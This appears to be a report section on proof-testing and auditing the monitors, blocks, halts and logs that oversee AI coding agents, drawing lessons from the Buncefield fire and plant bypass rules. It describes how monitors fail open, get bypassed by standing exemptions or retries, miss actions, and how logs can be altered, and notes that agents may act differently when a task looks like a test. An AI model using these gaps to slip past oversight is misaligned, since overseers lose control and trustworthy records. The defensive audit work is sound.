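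At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge on a fuel tank at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, stuck while the tank was filling with petrol. The gauge's alarms couldn't sound because its reading stayed below the levels that would trigger them. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it didn't work. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the top of the tank, and just after six the vapour exploded. The fire lasted five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

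The two regulators that investigated the fire, acting as the Competent Authority, published the official account of its causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011. The switch had a test lever that, when raised, made the alarm circuit respond as if the tank were too full. Afterwards the tester was supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it, because its lowest position disabled the switch. That position existed only because the same model could also detect low fuel levels, which this tank didn't need. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and they never fitted it. After each periodic test they left the lever either in the disabling position or free to fall into it.

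The switch probably passed its tests, because raising the lever took it out of the disabling position and the alarm would have sounded every time. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests indicated the switch was working, while the operating staff said it was not.

More frequent testing wouldn't have helped, because if each test has a probability q of leaving the function disabled until the next one, the function is disabled for a fraction q of the time, however often it is tested. At Buncefield, q may have been close to 1. Only a check after the test, or a design that can't stay in the wrong state, reduces q. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The equivalent for an agent's monitor is a test that changes no settings, or a temporary setting that expires by itself.

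Another safeguard at the depot, a red emergency stop button on the control room's screen, had never worked. It was meant to close all the valves on the sides of the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it to the system. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. Pressing it once on a quiet day would have shown that it did nothing, although even a working button might have taken several minutes to close the valves.

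A test also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. By the first week of April 2004 staff knew that the earlier switch on the same tank was broken, but the tank stayed in use and a replacement didn't arrive until 1 July. In the agent example with full monthly tests, a three-month repair time would undo most of the benefit of testing. On average, the monitor would work for 20 months, have a hidden fault for half a month and then wait three months for repair, so it would be broken about 15% of the time instead of 2.5%. The company could avoid this by pausing the affected agents until the repair is finished.

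According to the Competent Authority, the depot's independent audits focused on whether a system was in place and didn't check whether people used it or whether it was effective.

### A test procedure for agents

In the invented case of the deleted customer records, the company could have put a decoy table of made-up customers in the same database and had a test script send a command to delete it. A complete test of the block might go like this:

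1. Record the monitor's settings before touching anything.
2. Write down which enforcement point should refuse the action, how quickly, and who should receive an alert.
3. Send a harmless action that the monitor must flag, along the route an agent would use.
4. Query the target directly to confirm that nothing changed, and query it again later in case the action was only delayed.
5. Compare the time from request to refusal with the time the real harm would take.
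6. Find the entry in the monitor's log and confirm that the alert arrived.
7. Remove the decoy and any temporary access, confirm that the settings match those in step 1, and confirm that the monitor still blocks.

The first step corresponds to what Green and Bell call the "as found" condition. If a tester notices that the monitor is in record-only mode and corrects it before starting, the test will pass and the company will never learn that the monitor blocked nothing for the previous month. At Buncefield, noting the lever's position before each test might have revealed the problem. Green and Bell also want the record to include the testers' names, the date, any repairs and repeat tests, the condition in which the testers left the equipment, and whether the function would have worked if needed.

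Evidence that the action stopped has to come from the target system, because a log entry with the word "blocked" shows only that the monitor reached that line of its program. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard for agents, with rules written in the formal language Lean, by checking whether the tool calls it stopped had executed. None of the 1,702 stopped calls on one benchmark had. The paper also replayed runs without the guard and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed something. This comparison matters because stopping a call that would have failed anyway is not evidence that the guard works. The company with the decoy table can make the same comparison by confirming, in a copy of the system with the monitor switched off, that the test command deletes the table.

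When several controls could stop the same action, the tester needs to know which one did. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a shutdown valve that can receive a closing signal from two separate safety systems. If the valve closes, it's hard to tell whether both systems responded or just one. Similarly, if the database refuses the decoy deletion because the test account lacks permission, the test shows that the permission check works but doesn't test the monitor. The account therefore needs permission to delete the decoy.

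A halt needs its own test because the agent's window can go quiet while its helper programs, scheduled jobs and credentials remain active. The tester can start a disposable run with a helper program that writes the time to a file every second, a job scheduled for ten minutes later, and a temporary credential. After the halt, the tester reads the last line in the file to see when the helper stopped, waits to confirm that the scheduled job doesn't run, and tries the credential to confirm that the service refuses it.

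Green and Bell also call for tests of what happens when a signal or power supply is lost. For agents, this means disconnecting the monitor, preferably in a copy of the system, and confirming that the gate fails closed. Similarly, Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, built a fault-injection interface into a prototype emergency stop for autonomous vehicles so that they could trigger each of the stop's fault responses on purpose.

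Injecting faults can show how good the proof test is. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes software that creates faults in five agent systems, including one in which a guardrail lets through a request it should block. The software logs each fault in a separate record, so the researchers know what a detector should have found. A company could do this in a copy of its own system. If it introduced 20 different faults and its monthly test detected 14, the estimate of c would be 70%. With so few faults, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 88%, and the estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the company thought to introduce.

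### Alert-only, staging and live tests

The easiest way to test a monitor is to run it on old transcripts and count the flags. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI, the auto-review feature in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested in preliminary experiments. That's useful evidence about detection, but the flags weren't connected to anything that could block an action, so the experiments couldn't show whether a block would have followed. An alert-only test can also confirm that the flag reaches someone's phone. An end-to-end test checks that the action was actually stopped.

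Either kind can run on the live system or in staging, a separate copy that engineers use to try things out. Staging is safer, but its settings, accounts and alert routes often differ from the live ones, and many connection faults are likely to lie in those differences.

| Hidden fault | Old transcripts | End-to-end test in staging | End-to-end test on the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor no longer recognises deletions | Found | Found if staging has the same version | Found |
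| The live monitor is in record-only mode | Missed | Missed unless staging has the same setting | Found |
| A hook crashes on some laptops | Missed | Usually missed | Found on the laptops in the test |
| Alerts go to someone who has left the company | Missed | Missed if staging alerts go elsewhere | Found |
| A halt leaves a helper program running | Missed | Found | Found |

Some faults exist in only one part of the live system. For example, the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms did nothing for eleven months, but a test message on any other platform would have passed. Every route listed in the coverage check therefore needs its own test.

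Staging is still the right place for tests that could do damage, such as cutting off the monitor or halting everything at once. A sensible division is to run the full range of tests there and a small, safe end-to-end test on every live route.

If a change causes a fault, a test after that change catches it within minutes. Tests should follow changes to the monitor, the harness, the agents' tools, the permissions and the alert system. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests after a change, in its method for repairing the policies that govern agents. At Buncefield, the replacement switch was a new type, and IChemE notes that nobody had assessed the change.

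Scheduled tests are still necessary because some faults arise without any change the company knows about. For example, a security certificate expires, a cloud provider changes a default, or the person on call loses access to a cluster. Suppose 80% of the hidden faults in the agent example came with the company's own changes, and a full test after each change found them immediately. The remaining faults would arise at 0.01 a month, and a yearly scheduled test would give a PFDavg of about 0.06 instead of 0.25.

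### How many passes a claim needs

A single pass shows that the action stopped once. If the system fails to stop a flagged action with probability p, independently each time, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that wants to claim a failure rate under 1%, with 95% confidence, needs so many passes that a system with a 1% failure rate would produce them at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

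The company therefore needs 299 passes without a failure to claim a failure rate under 1%. It would need 29 to claim a rate under 10%, and 2,995 to claim one under 0.1%. If the tester wants to allow for one failure, the 1% claim requires 473 tests. Twelve monthly passes in a row support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 22%.

The calculation assumes independent tests, but repeats of one test are rarely independent. If a script sends the same command through the same harness on the same laptop 299 times, all 299 results depend on one set of settings. If those settings are right, every repeat will pass, but the monitor could still fail on another laptop that lacks a library it needs.

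Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a company runs m repeats in each configuration, and ρ measures how alike the results within a configuration are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then n tests carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 tests, made up of 30 repeats in each of 10 configurations, and ρ at 0.9, this comes to about 11. Eleven passes support a claim of under roughly 24%.

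LEANGUARD's 1,702 stopped calls would support a failure rate below 0.2% if they were independent. They came from several models and many tasks, which makes independence more plausible, but they all went through the same guard on one benchmark. They are good evidence that this guard stops the calls it denies, but they can't show how often a company would install it wrongly.

A better sample is randomly chosen live sessions, spread over different machines, tools, accounts and times of day. Even then, the results apply only to the system as it was during the tests. If the company spreads 299 tests over a year and replaces the harness in June, the passes from before June are evidence about the old harness.

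One test is enough to find a gate in record-only mode, because the gate lets everything through. A sample of 299 is useful for a gate that fails open when the monitor times out, which might happen in only 1% of calls, so a single test would miss the fault 99 times out of 100. It makes more sense to test every route once for fixed settings and save the repetitions for time-outs, heavy load and other conditions that vary between calls.

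### OpenAI's automated probers

Few companies will run 299 tests by hand. In its plan of action after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI says it is adding "automated probers" that will regularly test whether its controls are working as intended. It is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. Separately, it is developing tools that use its own models to check its research environments for security weaknesses in software components, supporting services and configuration. OpenAI made its first assessments with existing security teams and is working toward more autonomous and continuous testing.

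This is the closest thing to a proof-testing programme in an AI company's published plans. It responds to a weakness in the July evaluations, which depended on isolation that failed. But the plan gives no test intervals, pass criteria or results. It lists the probers under detection, so a probe might end when an alert appears. Such a probe would have passed on 27 June, because the failure came after the alert.

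OpenAI's newer rules could have their own end-to-end tests. A tester could raise a severe alert about a disposable evaluation and check whether staff pause it within 30 minutes. Once OpenAI has software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers a page, a tester could arrange for nobody to answer and see whether the evaluation stops. The test of the company-wide shutdown tool needs to include runs with missing or wrong labels, because the tool is most likely to overlook those.

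### The risks of testing on the live system

Engineers have good reasons to dislike live tests. HSE lists components that a test would destroy and others that can't be tested without putting workers in danger. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of fire detectors on an offshore platform, which nobody would want to test by starting a fire. An agent's monitor is easier to test safely because decoys are easy to create in software. If the agent tries to delete a table of made-up customers and the block fails, the company loses no real data.

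The risk is greater for halts, because stopping every agent in a company interrupts real work and restarting them can cause other problems. For shutdown valves, industrial plants use what Rausand and Lundteigen call partial stroke testing. They move the valve perhaps 15% of the way, enough to show that it isn't stuck but not enough to disturb production. Companies can likewise use the real halt command on one disposable run. This doesn't show whether the command can handle thousands of runs at once, so the full test has to wait for a planned interruption, such as the gap between two training runs. A real emergency halt also counts as a test if somebody measures how completely it worked.

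Some tests leave the agents without protection while they last. Let d be the time the monitor is out of action during each test. The average probability of failure is then about λT/2 + d/T, and the best interval is

T = √(2d/λ)

With d at one hour and λ at 0.05 a month, T is about a week. Testing more often would lose more protection than it gained. This limit doesn't apply to tests that leave the monitor on, which is a reason to prefer decoys to procedures that take the monitor offline. Companies with two monitors on the same route should also test them one at a time.

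These precautions don't remove all the risk. A script may name the wrong table by mistake, so the first run should be in staging, and somebody should confirm that the backups work before the first live test. But without live tests, the company won't find out whether the block works until an agent tries to delete the real records.

### When staff or agents know it's a test

People respond differently to an alert they know is a drill. If the security team knows a test is coming, the test measures how fast the team can respond when it's prepared. That's fine for checking the equipment, but a test of the human decision has to arrive unannounced, through the usual channel, and look like any other alert. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when they will happen.

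The drawback is that staff may start to assume that every alert is a test. With one unannounced test a month and two real emergencies a year, 12 of the year's 14 severe alerts would be tests. The company can require staff to carry out the whole response, including the pause, before anyone tells them whether the alert was real, so that it doesn't matter much what they suspect. This works only if the test uses a disposable run, since staff will soon resent pausing real work for tests.

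Agents may also behave differently when a task looks artificial. This doesn't matter for most connection tests, because a script can send the harness the same tool call the model would have sent, and the harness will treat it the same way. When a test does need the model to attempt an action, the tester has to count the attempts. If the agent declines to delete the decoy table, the table survives without the monitor doing anything, so the tester should record "no test" rather than "pass".

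The monitor may respond to signs of a test, particularly if it is a language model. It might flag a table called "test_delete_me" for its name alone, or allow the deletion because the data is obviously worthless. Decoys therefore need ordinary names and plausible contents. Test accounts also need the same treatment as other accounts. If engineers tire of the alerts and exempt the test account from blocking, the tests will start to fail even if blocking still works for other accounts. If they exempt a whole group that includes the test account, no account in that group will be blocked until the exemption is removed.

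## Overrides and the record of what happened to each flag

A proof test follows one planted action from the flag to the refusal. Ordinary work produces many more flags, and a company can check those too if it has recorded what happened to each one.

An override is a decision to let a flagged action go ahead. For example, an engineer reads the flag on a delete command, confirms that the table is old test data, and allows that command. The 27 June advice that OpenAI's evaluation did not need to stop had the effect of an override for a whole run.

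A standing bypass is a setting or exemption that disables a block until someone revokes it. An engineer can create one by clicking "don't ask again" instead of "allow". This takes no more effort, but it also allows every later command of the same kind before anyone has seen them.

Sometimes nobody answers the flag. The harness then refuses the action or lets it through, depending on its time-out setting. If the action goes through, the target system looks the same as it would after an override. A company that records both as "allowed" can't tell how many of those actions a person chose to allow. It also won't know what to fix. Bad overrides call for better information or training, forgotten bypasses need an expiry date, and unanswered flags need more staff or an automatic refusal.

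### What an override record contains

Suppose an agent asks to delete twelve tables of test data, the monitor flags the request, and the engineer on call allows it. A usable record has seven fields:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | Number 4417, "bulk deletion", with the monitor's version |
| Action | The full command, with the names of all twelve tables |
| Who decided | The database engineer on call, at 14:06 |
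| Reason | The test ended in May, and its owner confirmed that nobody needs the data |
| Expiry | 14:36, or as soon as the twelve tables are gone |
| Substitute protection | A backup from 13:50, which the engineer restored once to check it |
| Later outcome | Twelve tables deleted and no data missed after 30 days |

The action field needs the full command because a log can mention every action without showing exactly what the agent did. Nian and colleagues measure separately whether an action appears in the log and whether enough fields survive to reconstruct it. A log that records a database call without its arguments does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

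Naming the twelve tables also stops people from applying the approval to other tables. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its auto-mode classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but had wrongly treated something earlier in the session as permission. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. A person who finds an old entry reading "deletion allowed" could easily make the same mistake.

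The record should also link to earlier attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

Nian and colleagues show that whether someone followed a rule is "undecidable" if every relevant log entry lacks a field needed to decide it, however many events the log contains. Suppose a company forbids people to approve deletions by agents they started themselves. If its log omits who started each agent, an auditor can't check this for any deletion. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is mathematically simple, but it's a good reason to write the rules before designing the log.

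Busy people skip the reason field. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined 4.4 million warnings that prescribing software showed to staff in two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95% of them, and for 37.7% the researchers found no recorded reason. Making the field compulsory would produce more entries, but not necessarily truthful ones, so an auditor still has to compare some of the reasons with the actions.

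Someone also has to return later and fill in the outcome. Otherwise the company never learns which of its overrides were mistakes.

### How chemical plants manage bypasses

Chemical plants sometimes need to bypass a safety device, such as to repair or test it while the plant runs. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 permits this under certain conditions. In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, Elliott quotes the main clauses of the standard's second edition. His employer, Schneider Electric, sells software for managing bypasses, but the clauses don't depend on its product.

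A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Compensating measures are planned, documented ways of managing the risk while the safety system is degraded, such as a second sensor. Operators must know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. A note in the standard also suggests enforcing time limits and capping the number of bypasses active at once.

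Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, quotes further clauses. Every bypass needs authorisation, a visible indication and an entry in a bypass log. Plants should also install bypasses so that alarms and the manual shutdown keep working. The switch on Anthropic's contractor platforms would not have met this last requirement, because it turned off logging along with blocking.

Companies turn these clauses into permits. The *EHSS North America Business Critical EHS Device Bypass Permit* from Mosaic, a fertiliser producer, limits a bypass to seven days, after which staff need a new permit. If no equivalent device can take over, Chevron requires continual monitoring by a qualified person who can provide the same protection by hand. An industrial safety guide, *EHS Best Practice- Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018), recommends reviewing all active bypasses weekly.

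The time limit matters because time in bypass adds almost directly to the probability that the protection fails when needed. A block that fails on one occasion in 40 for other reasons, and also spends seven days a year in bypass, is unavailable about 4.4% of the time. If someone forgets to remove the bypass for three months, that rises to about 27%.

Bypasses are easy to forget because usually nothing bad happens. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety centre (CCPS), calls for reassessing any permit that lasts many hours, since conditions may have changed and the compensating measures may no longer be valid. It also warns that bypassing without consequences can give staff a false sense of security. For bypasses that plants need at start-up, the web version (AIChE, 2018) recommends a timer that automatically restores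 the protection.

The order of the steps also affects whether the log is complete. Jefferson Lab's *Interlock Bypass Procedure*, from a US physics laboratory, has staff record a bypass before they install it and remove the bypass before they remove its tag or log entry. Every installed bypass is therefore in the log, though the log may briefly list one that isn't installed. Chevron adds a check that the protection works again after the bypass is removed, which for an agent's monitor would be a proof test.

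### Permission modes that skip approval

Claude Code has a standing bypass, a mode that skips its permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in this mode. Anthropic published that figure a week before auto mode started becoming the default on several plans, so the share may have fallen since.

If a company's developers worked this way, no other control protected those sessions, and harmful actions were spread evenly over all sessions, a quarter of harmful actions would occur in sessions where nothing could block them. If the company had calculated its 41% from measurements of the four links with nobody in bypass, it would actually stop about 31% of harmful actions.

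Most of the plant rules also apply here. Before a developer turns on the mode, someone else approves it for a named project, and the mode ends with the session or the working day. The monitor keeps logging its verdicts while its blocks are off, and the command that halts the agent still works. A weekly list shows every bypass still in effect.

Chevron's human substitute doesn't work for AI agents, because a person watching a screen can't stop a deletion that takes four seconds. The substitute has to be technical, such as a sandbox with no credentials for live systems. AIChE recommends checking that a substitute works before relying on it, so somebody should confirm that the sandbox can't reach the customer database.

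These rules would be excessive for an agent in a disposable environment that contains nothing of value. If developers needed a permit there, they would probably learn to avoid the permit system. The company could approve such environments once, as a group, and require individual permits for all others.

Allow rules, which let chosen commands run without a prompt, are easier to overlook than a mode. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do practically anything a shell command can. Auto mode ignores these broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An auditor therefore has to check both the settings file and the current mode.

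### Reconciling 1,000 flags

To reconcile flags with outcomes, an auditor takes the monitor's full list of flags for a period and looks up each identifier in the logs of the harness and the approval system. Every flag should have one final outcome. Here is an invented month:

| Final record | Flags | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 640 | Whether the target system stayed unchanged |
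| Released by a named person | 210 | Whether the override record is complete and the person had the authority |
| Timed out | 90 | Whether the harness refused the action or ran it |
| None | 60 | What happened in each case |
| Total | 1,000 | |

Sixty of the flags, or 6%, have no final record. If the other records are right, between 640 and 790 flagged actions didn't go ahead, depending on what happened in the time-outs and the cases with missing records. If the auditor confirms that the harness refuses actions on a time-out, the range narrows to between 730 and 790.

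A flag can lack a final record for harmless reasons, such as a run that crashed before the harness wrote its result, or two systems that use different identifiers for the same call. But somebody may also have released the action by a route that keeps no log. Checking where the 60 cases cluster can help identify the cause. If 50 of them come from one version of the harness, the cause is probably a software fault, but if 50 come from one team in the week before a product launch, the auditor should talk to that team.

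The percentage of flags unaccounted for can be much higher for dangerous actions than the overall 6%. If 50 of the 1,000 flags concerned deletions and 30 of those have no final record, 60% of the flagged deletions are unaccounted for.

IEC (2003), the since-superseded first edition of IEC 61511, places a similar duty on process plants. It requires them to analyse discrepancies between the safety system's expected and actual behaviour, and to monitor the actions taken after each demand on the system. In a note, it specifies that this means all discrepancies. Every flag that an agent's monitor raises on a dangerous action is such a demand.

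Next, the auditor checks whether the 640 blocks happened. A log can contain blocks that didn't. For example, a monitor in record-only mode can write "block" for an action it would have stopped, or a parallel check can return its verdict after the tool has run. The auditor draws a random sample of 100 actions logged as blocked and looks for their effects in the target system's records, such as a database's audit log.

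If a log records 640 blocks, an auditor can check a random sample of 100 to see whether the blocked actions changed their targets. If no target changed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 18 of the 640 blocks failed, because if 18 had failed, a sample of 100 would miss all of them only about 4.5% of the time. If three of the 100 actions took effect, the best estimate is about 19 failures among the 640. There may be few enough deletions and payments to check every one.

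Reconciliation can't detect an action that the monitor never flagged. The contractor platforms had no recorded flags, so reconciliation would have found none unaccounted for.

### Separate entries for attempt, verdict, enforcement and effect

Many of these checks depend on distinguishing four facts: the action the agent attempted, the monitor's verdict, what the enforcement point did, and what changed at the target. Each fact is available to different software, so each needs its own entry, linked by a shared identifier for the call.

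| Verdict | Enforcement | Effect at the target | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refused | None | The block worked |
| Deny | Refused | Changed | The block failed, or another call made the same change |
| Deny | No entry | Changed | Record-only mode or a broken connection |
| Deny | Released by a person | Changed | An override |
| No entry | No entry | Changed | The action didn't pass through the monitor, or the monitor failed open |
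| Allow | Passed on | None | The call failed for some other reason |

A single status field reading "blocked" could describe any of the first three rows, although only the first is a working block.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against four principles of EU data protection law. C-Trace keeps an audit trace of every event it observed and the verdict on each, and an accepted trace with blocked events removed. Later checks need the accepted trace because a blocked email shouldn't count as a disclosure. A reviewer needs the audit trace to see that the agent tried to send it.

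In the experiments, a separate program decides whether a violation got through by checking the accepted trace against the written policy, without using the monitor's rules. But the accepted trace is still a record of what the monitor let through. If a tool executed a call that the monitor had removed from the trace, the trace wouldn't show it, so an auditor would still need to check the target.

C-Trace also lets an outsider recheck verdicts. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy a second time in Rego, a language for access rules, so that standard software can run it on a stored trace. The two versions agreed on all 720 generated traces. An auditor can use such a copy to check whether the live monitor applied the intended rules, though an error in the description of an event would distort the verdicts of both versions.

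### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of flags that people release. In the invented month, it is 21% of all flags, or about 25% if the auditor excludes the 150 that timed out or have no final record. Companies should state which calculation they use.

Overriding most alerts can be correct. In the earlier example of 509 daily alerts with only 9 real ones, a reviewer who judged every case correctly would override 98% of them. The 95% rate in the Saudi hospitals doesn't prove that staff were careless. The software there showed 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and many of them may have been unnecessary. But in a sample the researchers assessed, the alerts that staff most often overrode wrongly were about drug allergies, which can be fatal.

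Research on prescribing looks at whether overrides were appropriate as well as how common they were. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out to review both questions systematically in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining warnings. The researchers then judged 496 overrides and found 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 included drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

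Nearly a third of the sampled overrides were wrong, although the override rate was far below the Saudi rate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the share of wrong overrides among all clinicians could well be lower.

Habit is the other explanation for a high override rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. Most of these prompts concern routine commands that no monitor has flagged, so this isn't strictly an override rate. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of agents' proposed plans, and takes the difference as a sign that people read plans more carefully. That's plausible, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the two rates would differ even if users read everything with equal care.

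Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of habit, since everyone saw a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, hardly more often than real users refuse ordinary prompts. The testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its classifier. Still, the drop is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

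Reviewers may release flagged actions because the flags are false alarms or because they have fallen into the habit of releasing them. To find out which, a company can have a second person judge a sample of flagged actions without seeing the first decision. If the second person would also have released nearly all of them, the monitor needs work; otherwise, the problem is with the reviewers. It would also help to plant dangerous actions and see whether reviewers catch them, measure how long reviewers take to decide, and compare decisions made early and late in a shift.

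A low override rate can hide problems. People may give up on legitimate work because the rule is too strict or its appeal process too slow. Overrides may also happen outside the log. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule is sensible, but the log of denials could then show a successful block even though the action took place a minute later.

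To find these cases, an auditor can take each block and search the target's records for the same action by any account in the following hour. A match belongs in the count of overrides and needs the same seven fields. It doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the person may have had good reasons and full authority.

### Protecting the log

All of these checks assume that nobody has changed the log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

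0. Anyone with access to the log can change entries without leaving a trace.
1. The storage is append-only, so it accepts new entries but nobody can delete or reorder old ones.
2. A hash chain links the entries, so a change to one breaks the links after it.
3. A digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that wrote them.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. In a chain, the hash for entry i also covers the previous hash:

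hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing entry 300 from "released" to "blocked" changes h₃₀₀ and every later hash. To detect such a change, an auditor recomputes the chain and compares the last hash with a copy stored elsewhere.

That outside copy is essential because someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the whole chain, and deleting the last twenty entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Signatures have a similar weakness if the signing key is on the machine where the agent runs, because anyone who controls the machine can sign false entries.

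The agent's account therefore shouldn't be able to change the log or read its keys. The harness can immediately send each entry to storage under a separate account, with permission only to add entries. Auto mode's default rules tell the classifier to block attempts to disable logging or edit the agent's own permissions, but this helps only if the classifier recognises the attempt. Storage permissions work without detecting the attempt, as long as the company keeps the log's credentials, like those of a shutdown tool, where no agent can read them.

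The same protection should cover administrators and the reviewers whose overrides are in the log. When a reviewer records the outcome of an override, the software should write a new entry that refers to the original, because editing the original would break the chain.

Even a signed chain doesn't prove that its entries were true when written, or that every event was logged. The harness can help with the second problem by numbering tool calls consecutively before the monitor sees them. If the log then contains calls 5,011 and 5,013 but not 5,012, an auditor can ask what happened to 5,012.

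Strong protection for records appears to be rare. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. They also report 617 security findings from an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, with 44% rated critical. Most of these findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model, so they reveal little directly about logs. Nian and colleagues use them only as indirect evidence, arguing that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to keep trustworthy records.

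The evidence that good logging adds little delay is more direct. Aegis, the software that intercepts tool calls, writes signed, hash-chained records, and 99% of its checks finished within 23.1 milliseconds. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set. If those attacks were independent, this would support a failure rate below about 6% for similar attacks. Aegis's developers ran these tests themselves and haven't yet fully audited a deployed system. The software's records identify the agent that made a call but only part of the chain of agents and people who delegated the work.

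If the log is gone, an auditor can recover very little. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote it. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in their main tests, but only 22% to 24% when all agent identifiers were removed. It also can't establish whether anyone followed a policy. For a flag with no surviving record, the auditor may still learn from the target system whether the action took effect, but probably not who let it through or why.

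## What an audit must collect, and what laws and standards ask for

After checking the routes, settings, response times and logs, an auditor has to combine the findings into an opinion. Customers, directors and regulators will rely on that opinion without seeing the evidence, so it has to state exactly what the auditor tested and which dates the tests covered. Accountants and security assessors worked out how to do much of this for ordinary software long before companies ran AI agents.

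### Good design and months of operation

Auditors distinguish a control that is well designed from one that worked throughout a period. SOC 2 reports, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined for companies that run systems or hold data for their customers, therefore come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout it. It also lists the auditor's tests and their results.

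Someone who reviewed only the design of Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers could have approved them during the eleven months when they blocked nothing on the contractor platforms. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor would have looked for evidence of blocks across the whole period, but only on platforms within the scope of the audit. In SOC 2, the company describes the system and chooses the controls that are supposed to meet the criteria, so it can have a clean Type 2 report that doesn't cover its agent monitor. Customers should check whether the list of tested controls includes the monitor.

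SP 800-53A, the US standards agency NIST's guide to assessing security controls, gives assessors three methods for collecting evidence. They can examine documents, settings and records; interview the people involved; or test the control by running it and comparing the actual and expected results. For each item, they record either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

To check whether an agent can be halted, the assessor would read the written procedure, ask the engineer on call how they'd stop a particular run, and then have them stop a disposable one. The three results may disagree, for example if the engineer's user account can't do what the procedure describes. NIST also lets assessors choose how thorough to be, so "assessed under SP 800-53A" can mean that someone only read a document.

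### Ranking the evidence for a working block

| Evidence, weakest first | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The company meant to block such actions | Nobody built the block |
| Configuration export | The setting was "block" at the time of the export | The hook crashes, or another setting cancels this one |
| Log entry | The monitor denied a real tool call | The call ran anyway |
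| Observed refusal at the target | An action did not take effect | The block fails on other routes or other days |

Who produced the evidence also matters. An export that the auditor takes directly from the running system is better than a screenshot from the team under audit.

The ranking applies to a single moment, so even its best evidence isn't enough for a Type 2 opinion. A refusal that an auditor watches on 30 June doesn't show that the block worked in March. For the earlier months, the auditor needs the logs, the settings history and the results of the company's own proof tests. If two tests succeed and the gate didn't change between them, they are fairly strong evidence that it worked throughout, though they could miss a temporary outage.

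Six months of logs are too long to read by hand, and language models are unreliable at checking whether events followed rules about their order, which is one of the most useful checks. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that models get worse at this as the events get further apart and the number of rules grows. They therefore used a language model only to label each event, and had an ordinary program check the sequence against a rule written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. With this method, even small models matched or beat leading models that judged the record by themselves.

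For a block, the auditor could apply this rule to the log entries for each tool call:

□(deny → (¬run W release))

Here □ means "at every point in the log", ¬ means "not", and W means "unless". After a denial, the call does not run unless a person releases it first. One counterexample disproves the claim that the block always worked. If the log already labels denials, releases and executions, the program doesn't need a language model.

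The auditor has to add a deadline, such as 30 minutes, to the requirement that "every flag eventually gets a decision." Without a deadline, the requirement isn't a safety property, and a log can't disprove it because an undecided flag could still get a decision later.

### A worked audit of a coding agent

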